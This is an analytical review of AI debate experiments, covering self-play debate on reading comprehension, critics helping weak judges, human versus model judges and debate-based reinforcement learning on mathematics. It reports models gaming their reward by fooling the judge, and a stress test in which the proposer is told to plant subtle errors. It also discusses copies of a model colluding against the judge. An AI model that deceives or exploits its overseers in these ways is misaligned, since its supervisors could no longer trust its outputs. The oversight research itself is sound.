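Arnesen and colleagues ran this procedure twice. In each run, they took 1,252 QuALITY questions and held two branching debates on each, with a different side as the target. Each debate produced three pairs, so a run produced 1,252 × 2 × 3 = 7,512 pairs, the number they report. The judge had to read four transcripts per branching debate, or 10,016 per run.

The model trained on transcripts wrote the debates for the first iteration. Training on the resulting pairs produced a stronger model, which wrote the debates for the second. Arnesen and colleagues then pooled all 15,024 pairs and used them to train the final debater, starting again from the transcript-trained model. The final debater learned from debates that two earlier versions had each held against themselves, and it debated a copy of itself only in the tests. This self-play was more limited than that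 of the Go programs, whose opponents kept improving throughout training.

### Results on new questions

Arnesen and colleagues tested on 433 questions from the hard half of QuALITY, leaving out questions about any story that had appeared in the training transcripts.

In the tournament between versions of the model saved during training, each pair debated each question twice, swapping sides because one answer is often easier to defend. The version with the higher average confidence across both debates won. The model's win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% before self-play to 67% after. In direct debates, the final model beat the starting one 82.5% of the time.

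To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers had each version of the debater debate itself. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final version than with the starting one, and averaged over all versions, it was right 77% of the time. Unlike the judge in Radhakrishnan's experiment, this one received no further training while the debaters improved.

The same judge gained nothing from a consultant trained in a similar way. Before training, it accepted the consultant's answer 36% of the time, and afterwards about half the time, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If its accuracy was 68% both times, the average across all versions of the consultant, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

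| | Judge accepts a right answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy training | 54% | 18% |
| After consultancy training | 68% | 32% |

The consultant became 14 points more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. In self-play debate, both sides improve, so the judge becomes more accurate only if the improvement helps the side with the correct answer more than the other side. Arnesen and colleagues report that it did, but only slightly.

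The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both easier and harder questions. To measure difficulty, Arnesen and colleagues asked the debater from before self-play which side it would defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. Averaged over all versions of the debater, the judge was right on 82.5% of the questions where the model had chosen correctly and 65.7% of those where it had chosen wrongly. The researchers take the gain in both groups as a sign that the method might work with stronger models on harder questions.

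The experiment is an unusual test of supervision because the judge was more accurate than the debater. The judge was right 77% of the time without the story, while the debater chose the correct answer only 66% of the time with it. The debater had not trained to answer questions, so its score may understate what it knew. Even so, the experiment tested whether a strong judge answers more accurately after two weak debaters have practised arguing, not whether a judge can supervise a model that is better than it at finding the answer.

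The final debaters were still weak. On the question about the girlfriend, they quoted far more of the story than earlier versions did, and several of the quotations were relevant. But one debater accused its opponent of inventing a quotation, then quoted the same sentence itself as if to correct it.

### Whether 433 questions are enough

Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for the rise in accuracy, which means that if training had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million times. They do not say which test they used, and the p-value is surprisingly small for a gain of 4 percentage points on 433 questions, or about 17 more correct verdicts.

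Suppose the judge had read one debate per question from the starting model and one from the final model, and its accuracy had risen from 75% to 79%. A standard test comparing the two percentages gives p ≈ 0.16, which is not significant. A paired test is more sensitive because it uses only the questions on which the verdict changed. In the most favourable case, 17 verdicts changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁷, or about 0.000015, which is still 15 times too large.

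The reported p-value must therefore be based on more than one right-or-wrong verdict per question for each of the two models. Arnesen and colleagues describe the finding as a relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy, so they probably combined the debates from all the saved versions, perhaps with several debates per question. They may also have tested the judge's probabilities, which can reveal changes too small to alter a verdict. The standard test would need about 5,300 independent debates from each model, or 12 per question, to reach a p-value of one in a million.

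Repeated debates on the same question are not independent, however. If one sentence in a story settles the question, debaters can use it in every debate on that question. A test that treated these debates as independent would produce too small a p-value, and readers can't tell whether this happened without knowing which test was used. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than the "one in a million" figure.

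A p-value of this kind also does not show whether training the model again would give the same result. Arnesen and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a second set of models, which they trained with the same procedure to give only one speech each. With these models, too, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilful. This also makes it unlikely that Radhakrishnan saw no effect just because those debates had only one speech per side. Other differences between the studies might still explain the different results, including the judge, the training method and the choice of questions.

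The evidence for a contrast with consultancy is weaker. In the one-speech experiments, the judge also became somewhat more accurate as consultants improved, but the trend was too noisy to be significant (p > 0.15). The trend for debate was significant, but showing that the two trends differ would require comparing them directly. The team's preliminary experiments had also shown a similar rise in accuracy without a contest between the debaters.

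### The gaps that later work has tried to fill

Arnesen and colleagues describe the gain as small and urge caution because earlier debate experiments had mixed results. They tested only reading comprehension, with an information gap instead of a capability gap. They point to one early sign that debate could also work across a capability gap, a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4o debaters on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Michael, one of the three researchers, called those results very preliminary in his talk.

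Stronger debaters might also find strategies that this 8-billion-parameter model could not. Arnesen and colleagues mention obfuscated arguments, which are long, complicated chains of reasoning with a mistake that an honest opponent cannot find or explain briefly. Human debaters used such arguments in earlier experiments at OpenAI. Because this model misattributes its own quotations, the absence of obfuscated arguments in its debates is weak evidence that training would avoid them in stronger debaters.

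In the same talk, Michael described a more basic gap, which is that the experiment made the supervisor more accurate, while the goal is to train more accurate models. He expected this to take as much investment as companies put into RLHF, with many people giving feedback, because current models were still poor at both judging and debating. He also thought researchers had not worked out how the judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training still improves the model. The QuALITY experiments avoid that problem because one of the two answers is always correct.

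Later training experiments have mostly changed the design instead of repeating it. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with no hidden text and no assigned sides. It mainly measures whether the proposer's own solutions improve.

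## What made the judges more accurate

Arnesen and colleagues' judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after a consultancy, averaged over all versions of their models. Several differences between the two formats could explain the gap. In a debate, the judge sees evidence for both answers and can compare the two cases, and each debater can expose the other's mistakes. Practising against an opponent may also teach a model to argue in ways that help the judge more. To separate these possibilities, Arnesen and colleagues added two formats that lie between consultancy and debate.

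### From one consultant to a debate

In *ensembled consultancy*, a different consultant argues for each of the two answers. The judge reads the two cases separately, and the experimenters average the judge's probabilities. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both cases together and gives a single verdict. The consultants never see each other's speeches, so they can't reply to each other. They are copies of the same model, which Arnesen and colleagues trained to win ordinary consultancies.

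The table also separates the easier questions, where the debater chose the correct side before self-play, from the harder ones.

| Format | What it adds | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | a case for the other answer | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | both cases in one reading | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
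| Debate | an opponent, during training and in the debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The first step adds 4 points of accuracy. Suppose a judge tends to believe whoever is speaking. It gives the right answer a 70% chance after hearing the case for it, but only 40% after hearing the case for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, this judge is right only when the consultant defends the right answer. Averaging the two readings cancels out the judge's tendency to agree, so the side with the stronger evidence wins. The right answer gets (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55, and the judge chooses it whichever consultant it hears first.

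Reading both cases together adds another 3 points to the judge's accuracy. The judge can weigh one quotation against another, and may notice a conflict that neither consultant pointed out.

Only 2 points remain for debate itself, in which debaters can answer each other and have also trained against an opponent. The experiments with one speech per side help separate these two effects. Neither side sees the other's speech before writing, so debate and double consultancy differ only in how the models trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. Training against an opponent therefore helped the judge even when the debaters could not reply.

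The judge was also just as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech debates. Debaters can reply to each other in the second speech, so it should have helped if refutation were an important cause of the judge's improved accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that explicit refutation does not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions in their setting.

Their result does not rule out refutation as a benefit of debate in general. Either the judge ignored good rebuttals or the debaters did not write any, which is quite plausible given how weak these debaters were. Debaters also know which answer the other side will defend, so they can attack it in their openings. Almost all of debate's lead over double consultancy came from the harder questions, where it was 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. These figures come from two-speech debates, so we cannot tell from them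 whether the replies or the training caused the lead.

### More quotation, less repetition

The comparison of formats explains most of debate's lead over consultancy, but not why the judge became more accurate as the debaters trained. With double consultancy, the judge was about as accurate overall as with debate, but its accuracy did not rise with training.

Accuracy more likely rose because training changed how much of the story the judge saw. By the end of training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before self-play. The consultant used 70% fewer quotations, although this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first speech, even though it was prompted to use new material.

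When debaters quote more of the story, a judge that cannot read it has more evidence, which fits Khan and colleagues' results with quotations alone. But the link between quotation and accuracy is a correlation. Both rose during the same training, and the experiment did not include debaters who learned to argue better while quoting the same amount.

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent would encourage quotation because a claim without evidence looks weak beside a well-supported one. A judge who hears only one side can't make that comparison, so a consultant can rely on tactics such as repetition and confident assertion. These work about equally well for right and wrong answers, so a consultant that learns them becomes more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

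A test with another judge supports this account. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o, without training it, to judge the same models. Across model versions, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Some of what the consultants had learned seems to have worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

### Code and puzzles with nothing hidden

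When the judge can see everything, quotations from a hidden text cannot explain a gain in its accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this case on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics problems to the same experiment.

A proposer solves the problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both then speak in two more rounds. The judge, a weaker model from the same family, decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers did not train any of the models. For comparison, the judge also assessed the solution on its own, with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy), and with only the critic's opening.

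The scores below are macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by giving the same verdict every time. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of those verdicts that are right and R is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "incorrect" verdicts. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts is zero.

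| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
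| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

In the first three pairings, judges were 14 to 16 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and also more accurate than a judge that saw only the solution. The other two pairings showed no detectable difference between debate and consultancy, but their samples were too small to rule out a gain of 3 to 5 points from debate.

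Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. These false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judge's rate of rejecting correct solutions stayed about the same. The reported accuracy gains suggest that these points are shares of all verdicts. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's solutions were wrong, so even a fall of 7.3 points would mean that the judge caught roughly an additional 28% of these wrong solutions. This would be useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat its mistakes.

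### Two conditions for a useful critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps when two things are true. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Judges became more accurate in the three pairings where the critic was clearly a better classifier than the judge, but not in the two where their scores were within about a point of each other. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so the simpler explanation, that checking a solution is easier than finding one, does not predict which pairings gain.

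The researchers tested the first condition more directly by replacing the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with the 122B model that had written the critiques. With the stronger judge, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The critic had mostly supplied an ability that the weaker judge lacked. The original judge's instructions also accounted for some of the advantage. With simpler instructions, the original judge did better with consultancy, and debate led by only 7.3 points.

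To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed the reasoning behind samples of correct verdicts. In the three pairings where accuracy improved, the judge itself worked through the problem in at least 91% of the sampled debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. When a critic was present, these two judges tended to cite its opinion as evidence.

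A later analysis by Elasky and colleagues casts doubt on this second condition. In the larger Qwen pairing, one of those that gained, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the drop is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" what the critic said, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

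The proposed rule rests on only five pairings, and the researchers acknowledge that it is a hypothesis. They found it in the same data that supports it. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so they cannot tell from the data whether both are needed. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, and each critic came from the same family as its judge, so it might share the judge's blind spots.

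On the mathematics problems, debate beat consultancy in two of three pairings, including the gpt-oss pair that had gained nothing on programming. However, the gpt-oss judge scored no higher with debate (0.746) than with the solution alone (0.750). Debate beat consultancy there because the proposer's defence of its own solution misled the judge, lowering its consultancy score to 0.682. The larger Qwen judge did gain from debate, scoring 0.690 compared with 0.641 for the solution alone, but this gain was much smaller than debate's 15-point lead over consultancy.

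### What the critic's opening already contains

On programming and puzzles, the critic's opening produced the whole gain. In the three successful pairings, verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed 94% to 99% of the time. An earlier experiment similarly found that one-speech debates did as well as two-speech debates, but here the critic reads the solution before writing its opening and may say exactly where the solution fails. In reply to a question about the post, Elasky and colleagues explained that they count everything after this first exchange as rebuttal. Their result therefore suggests that one round of criticism is enough, whereas the earlier experiment found no benefit from criticism.

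More argument without criticism did not make the judges more accurate in their experiments. On programming, they gave the judge solutions from two consultants, each defending its own. The larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant (p = 0.24), and the smallest did significantly worse. This setup, called double consultancy, had helped the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' study, but there the two consultants always defended opposite answers.

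### Whether this is still debate

One commenter on the post, apparently Julian Michael, objected that the game is hardly adversarial, because the critic chooses its own side after reasoning about the solution and everyone can read that reasoning. The commenter said this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning one model helping another to mark answers. Oversight research needs to test the adversarial case, because a future model may be trying to win whether or not it is right.

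Elasky and colleagues agreed that their game is not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. They plan to train models on both this game and a zero-sum version. In their proposed reward scheme, debaters gain or lose points when they disagree and get nothing when they agree, unless they agree on a wrong answer, in which case both lose points. Without an answer key, the judge would have to decide whether the agreed answer is wrong.

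The reply does not answer the main objection. A weak judge was more accurate when a stronger model, acting as critic, gave it an honest second opinion. If the judge mostly adopted that opinion, the benefit depended on the critic's honesty. Training that rewards the critic for persuading the judge could change how often its criticisms are true.

The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. A judge that guesses at random scores better if it accepts half the solutions than if it accepts 90%, and consultancy makes judges accept more solutions. Elasky and colleagues answered this objection more convincingly, because plain accuracy also rose in the three successful pairings, by 7.6 to 10.9 points. Youden's J, on which random guessing scores zero however often the judge accepts, rose too.

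### Human and model judges

All the judges so far in this section were language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, compares them with people. Its researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the country only funded exploratory research and gave up when such flights proved unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement for three rounds, and neither copy had a hidden text to quote.

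Most judges chose between the same two statements before and after the debate, so the researchers could count changes of mind in both directions. Three groups of people judged debates this way, and two of them then discussed the question with others. A fourth group read debates but then answered a different question on the same subject, so the table omits it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and exclude the later discussions.

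| What people read | People | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 16 | 18 |

In the first group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). More people in this group started out wrong than right, so even random switching would have raised its accuracy somewhat. But about 35% of those who were wrong changed their answer, compared with only 11% of those who were right. With a consultant, the two rates were nearly equal, at 41% and 44%, yet people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

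The other two debate groups in the table give weaker support. In both, more people switched to the right answer than away from it, but neither change was significant after correction, and the gain in the third group was small. Even in the first group, only 53 of 92 people ended up with the right answer, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin.

Model judges that the researchers simply asked for an answer started from a much higher level:

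| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the drop for Gemma, a small open model, were significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already and had little room to improve. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the results with hidden stories.

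The researchers prompted models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so that they would start out wrong. Debate then moved some models towards the truth and others further away. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%.

The prompt told each model to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the models' false beliefs differ from the mistaken beliefs that people hold. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following its instructions. The paper's title is too sweeping because of this difference and because debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's answers when the model had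 no such prompt.

After the debate, the larger models were also far more accurate than the people, at 79% to 96% compared with 58%. Using them as judges in training would have produced more accurate rewards on these questions. But their lead came from facts they had learned before the debate, which would not help on a question whose answer was missing from their training data.

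## Reinforcement learning with a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic can help a weak judge mark a stronger model's solutions, but they did not use the marks to train anything. In 2026, two other groups each used such marks to train a language model on mathematics problems. The critic was a copy of the model, and the judge was a weaker model. Both groups then tested how many problems the trained model could solve. In the larger experiment, the Google DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer, Alice, gave a solution, the critic, Bob, criticised it, and the judge voted eight times. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran the smaller experiment.

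### Training for the first answer

Unlike Arnesen and colleagues, both groups let the judge read the whole problem and let the proposer choose its own answer, so no model is assigned a false answer to defend. The training succeeds if the proposer's answers become more accurate.

Only Alice's solutions matter after training, so Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about their paper that they mostly do not care what Bob writes, as long as her solutions improve. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth of the case, and they accept that he may lie. Irving and colleagues had hoped for more in 2018, when they proposed a game in which honesty would be the best strategy for every debater.

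According to Wells and colleagues, only one side proposes because when both debaters could choose an answer, they often wrote essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about irrelevant details. A critic assigned to assess the proposal gives the judge a real disagreement to settle.

A model does the judging because people would be too slow. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, and training needs verdicts on many attempts. The DeepMind team expects developers to use the current generation of models to reward the next one, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Their experiment imitates this arrangement on a small scale.

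### The DeepMind set-up

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and software can check each final answer. The team trained on a random half of the problems and tested on the other half. Alice and Bob are the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The larger model started slightly below that score and passed it after a little training, so most of the capability gap developed during training.

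The team compared four ways of rewarding Alice:

| Version | What the judge reads | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | the problem and Alice's solution | her share of the judge's eight votes |
| Debate | the same, plus Bob's critique | her share of the votes |
| Debate with rebuttal | the same, plus Alice's reply to Bob | her share of the votes, for both of her turns |
| Answer-key reward | there is no judge | 1 if her final answer matches the key, otherwise 0 |

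The version with no critic is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human annotators in RLHF with a model. When Bob takes part, his reward is the share of the votes that Alice does not win. Both reason in private before they write. The team capped Bob's critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, because without a cap he soon won almost every debate.

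For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, has the model write several versions of it and continues each one to a verdict, much as in Arnesen and colleagues' branching debates. So about half of the problems train Alice's solutions in a debate, and only about a third do when there is a rebuttal.

The judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, not whether her reasoning is. This makes the judge easy to score against the answer key, but it makes the judge's task harder because a faulty step does not prove that the answer is wrong. A judge that accepts Bob's criticism may still have to solve the problem.

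In one debate, from about two-thirds of the way through training, the problem defines two positive quantities that add up to 8 and asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The product shrinks as the two move apart, so the answer depends on how far apart they can be. Alice worked out a limit from a condition that is necessary but not sufficient, which gave her an answer of about 15.86. Bob replied that the quantities cannot reach her limit, because the cubic equation behind the problem would then have only one real solution, and it needs three. Bob was right (the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97), and the judge ruled against Alice.

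### Measuring the judge

Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well yes-or-no verdicts match the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts.

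Suppose that 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct, and compare three judges:

| Invented example | Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 30) | Alice's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before training | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Judge whom Alice has learned to fool | 69 | 24 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Judge whom Bob has learned to intimidate | 35 | 0 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.48 |

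When Alice learns to fool the judge, her reward rises and the MCC falls by almost half, although accuracy drops by only 9 points. A judge cannot get a high MCC, or a high macro-F1, by accepting everything. The MCC also falls when Bob gains too much influence, even though Alice's reward then goes down. The team therefore prefers the MCC to accuracy and treats a fall in the MCC as the sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns more by exploiting errors in the reward than by doing the task.

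The MCC could also fall because the proposer is improving and its remaining mistakes are subtler and harder for anyone to catch. That explanation does not fit the later part of the DeepMind runs without a critic, where Alice's accuracy fell along with the MCC.

### A higher peak

Each version reached its best accuracy on the test problems at some point during training:

| Version | Training runs | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
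|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer-key reward | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate beat the version with no critic by about two points. To put this in proportion, the team divides it by the largest improvement it could have expected, which is the difference between training with no critic and training on the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

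Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap. This estimate is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, the share would be 23%. If instead the answer-key peak were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66%.

The team calculates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. The researchers acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Using each run's best measurement as its peak may also bias the comparison, because a run that stays near its best for a long time has more chances of a lucky measurement than a run that peaks briefly.

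With the judge but no critic, Alice improved from below 66.7% to 72.6%, more than half of the improvement that the answer key produced. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why debate produced a larger gain, but they suspect that with a more reliable judge, Alice could keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward.

### Why holding the peak matters more

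After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell in training without a critic, while her reward kept rising. The MCC stayed stable for much longer with debate, and her accuracy stayed level from about 40% of the way through training.

Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks. In an invented example, a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training and can measure only the reward. With no critic, accuracy peaks at 73% at version 5 and then drops by a point per version, reaching 58% at version 20. The reward rises throughout, so the developer chooses version 20. With debate, accuracy reaches 75% at version 8 and stays there, so any later version is equally accurate. The chosen models therefore differ by 17 points, although the peaks differ by only two.

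The argument depends on accuracy also holding steady on the developer's own task. The DeepMind team had the answers to its mathematics problems, so it could check that accuracy held steady there, but only for as long as the runs lasted.

The team also checked whether training had settled. Self-play win rates can't show this, so the team had each version of Alice debate versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Until about 40% of the way through training, later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob. Later versions of Bob also did better against the same Alice, but only for about the first quarter of training. After those points, neither improved consistently, and the team saw no clear sign of cycling, where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one.

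### What debate costs, and a complication

Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak. To keep two-player training stable, the team used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A debate also takes more computation than a solution alone, because the model has to write a critique and the judge has to read it. Alice and Bob are the same model, so learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate models would need twice the memory. The team adds that the code is more complex and the training harder to get right.

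The lower learning rate in debate training complicates the main result. Alice changed more slowly, which may partly explain why she took longer to exploit the judge, alongside any effect of Bob. Slower training probably does not explain everything, because her accuracy levelled off well before the end. If debate were just a slower version of training with no critic, we would expect her accuracy to start falling soon after its peak, though how soon depends on how much slower the training was. Running the no-critic version at the lower learning rate would answer the question, but the paper describes no such run.

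### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Alice's rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues likewise found no benefit from anything after the critic's opening. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judge was too capable to need more help, since it could often work out the answer itself, so they weakened it by switching off its reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words.

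The rebuttal now helped. The MCC held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well in debates without one and worst with no critic, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge made Alice nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge in an ordinary debate.

The weakened judge's MCC was lower from the start, but in debates with a rebuttal it declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's did in ordinary debates. Kenton and colleagues infer that final accuracy may depend more on how fast a judge deteriorates than on how good it is, although training is slower with a worse judge. If so, a mediocre judge that doesn't get worse during training can be more useful to a developer than a good one that the model soon learns to fool.

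This may also explain why Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on programming problems and puzzles, since its judge answered with a single word, without reasoning first. It does not explain why rebuttals made the Lean proofs worse.

A rebuttal also gives Alice the last word. In an ordinary debate, Bob reads Alice's solution and adapts his critique to it, while she has to write a solution that withstands any objection he might choose. The DeepMind team regards this as a clear advantage for Bob. The rebuttal may have helped by making the contest more even, as well as by giving the judge more information.

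### Telling Alice to be wrong

To test whether training would overcome bad intentions, the team told Alice to deceive the judge by solving the problem in private, then writing a convincing solution with one subtle error that changed the final answer. At first Alice followed these instructions but sometimes revealed them, as in one response that included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, the model ignored the instructions and solved the problems correctly, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with normal instructions.

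The same thing happened without a critic, so it can't be attributed to debate specifically. A judge that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well gives the correct ones higher rewards, so the model learns to solve the problem and disregard an instruction that lowers its reward. As in the main experiment, debate had a higher peak and a more reliable judge.

With the weakened judge, the team also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict, defending Alice's mistakes and attacking her correct solutions. Alice's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in a normal debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

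Oddly, when the weakened judge had no critic to help it, telling Alice to mislead slowed Alice's exploitation of the judge. Alice's accuracy started lower than it did with normal instructions, then rose before the exploitation began. The team thinks Alice spent about the first fifth of training learning to ignore the prompt, and that by then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from tricking the judge.

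Kenton and colleagues call all this a relatively mild stress test, because a model can easily unlearn an instruction in its prompt. A goal that it picked up in earlier training and conceals might be much harder to remove, and they leave that test to future work. They also note in their post that debate works only if both sides try to win. Two copies of a model that shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge, so the team proposes training models by debate before they develop such an aim.

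### Alternatives that did worse

The team tried two ways of protecting the judge without a critic, and both did worse than the plain version. One was to show the judge two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and reward the one it preferred. Seeing a correct solution alongside a wrong one was meant to make the wrong one less convincing, but Alice learned to exploit this judge faster. This may be because the two final answers are often both right or both wrong. If Alice solves a given problem 70% of the time, both solutions are correct in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. In those 58% of pairs, the judge cannot use the final answer to choose, so the reward depends on whatever other features it favors.

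The other was to make Alice write her solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster. The team speculates that keeping to the format used up capacity she needed for the mathematics.

Some variants of debate also failed. In preliminary experiments, allowing draws or replacing Bob with a frozen critic (one that does not change while Alice trains) performed similarly to or worse than training with no critic.

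### The smaller experiment

Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic and Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems. In the shorter debate, the critic replies once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then answers the critique and the critic replies again. They compared these debates with answer-key reward and with "consultancy", which is the same as DeepMind's no-critic version.

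Before the experiment, the researchers expected the answer key to give the best results, consultancy the worst, and debate something in between. The results with the Llama judge matched this ranking. With Qwen3-30B as its own judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart. This judge could already distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

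| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | private, like the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | public, from MATH |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Runs | three with no critic, four of debate, one with the answer key | one random seed |
| Proposer accuracy with no critic | rises, then falls | rises |
| Proposer accuracy with debate | rises higher and holds | rises higher |
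| Judge during debate | stable for much longer than with no critic | increasingly rejects correct solutions |

In the longer debates with the Llama judge, the critic learned to attack every solution so harshly that the judge rejected many correct ones. The judge's accuracy therefore fell sharply after the first 50 steps, but the proposer kept improving.

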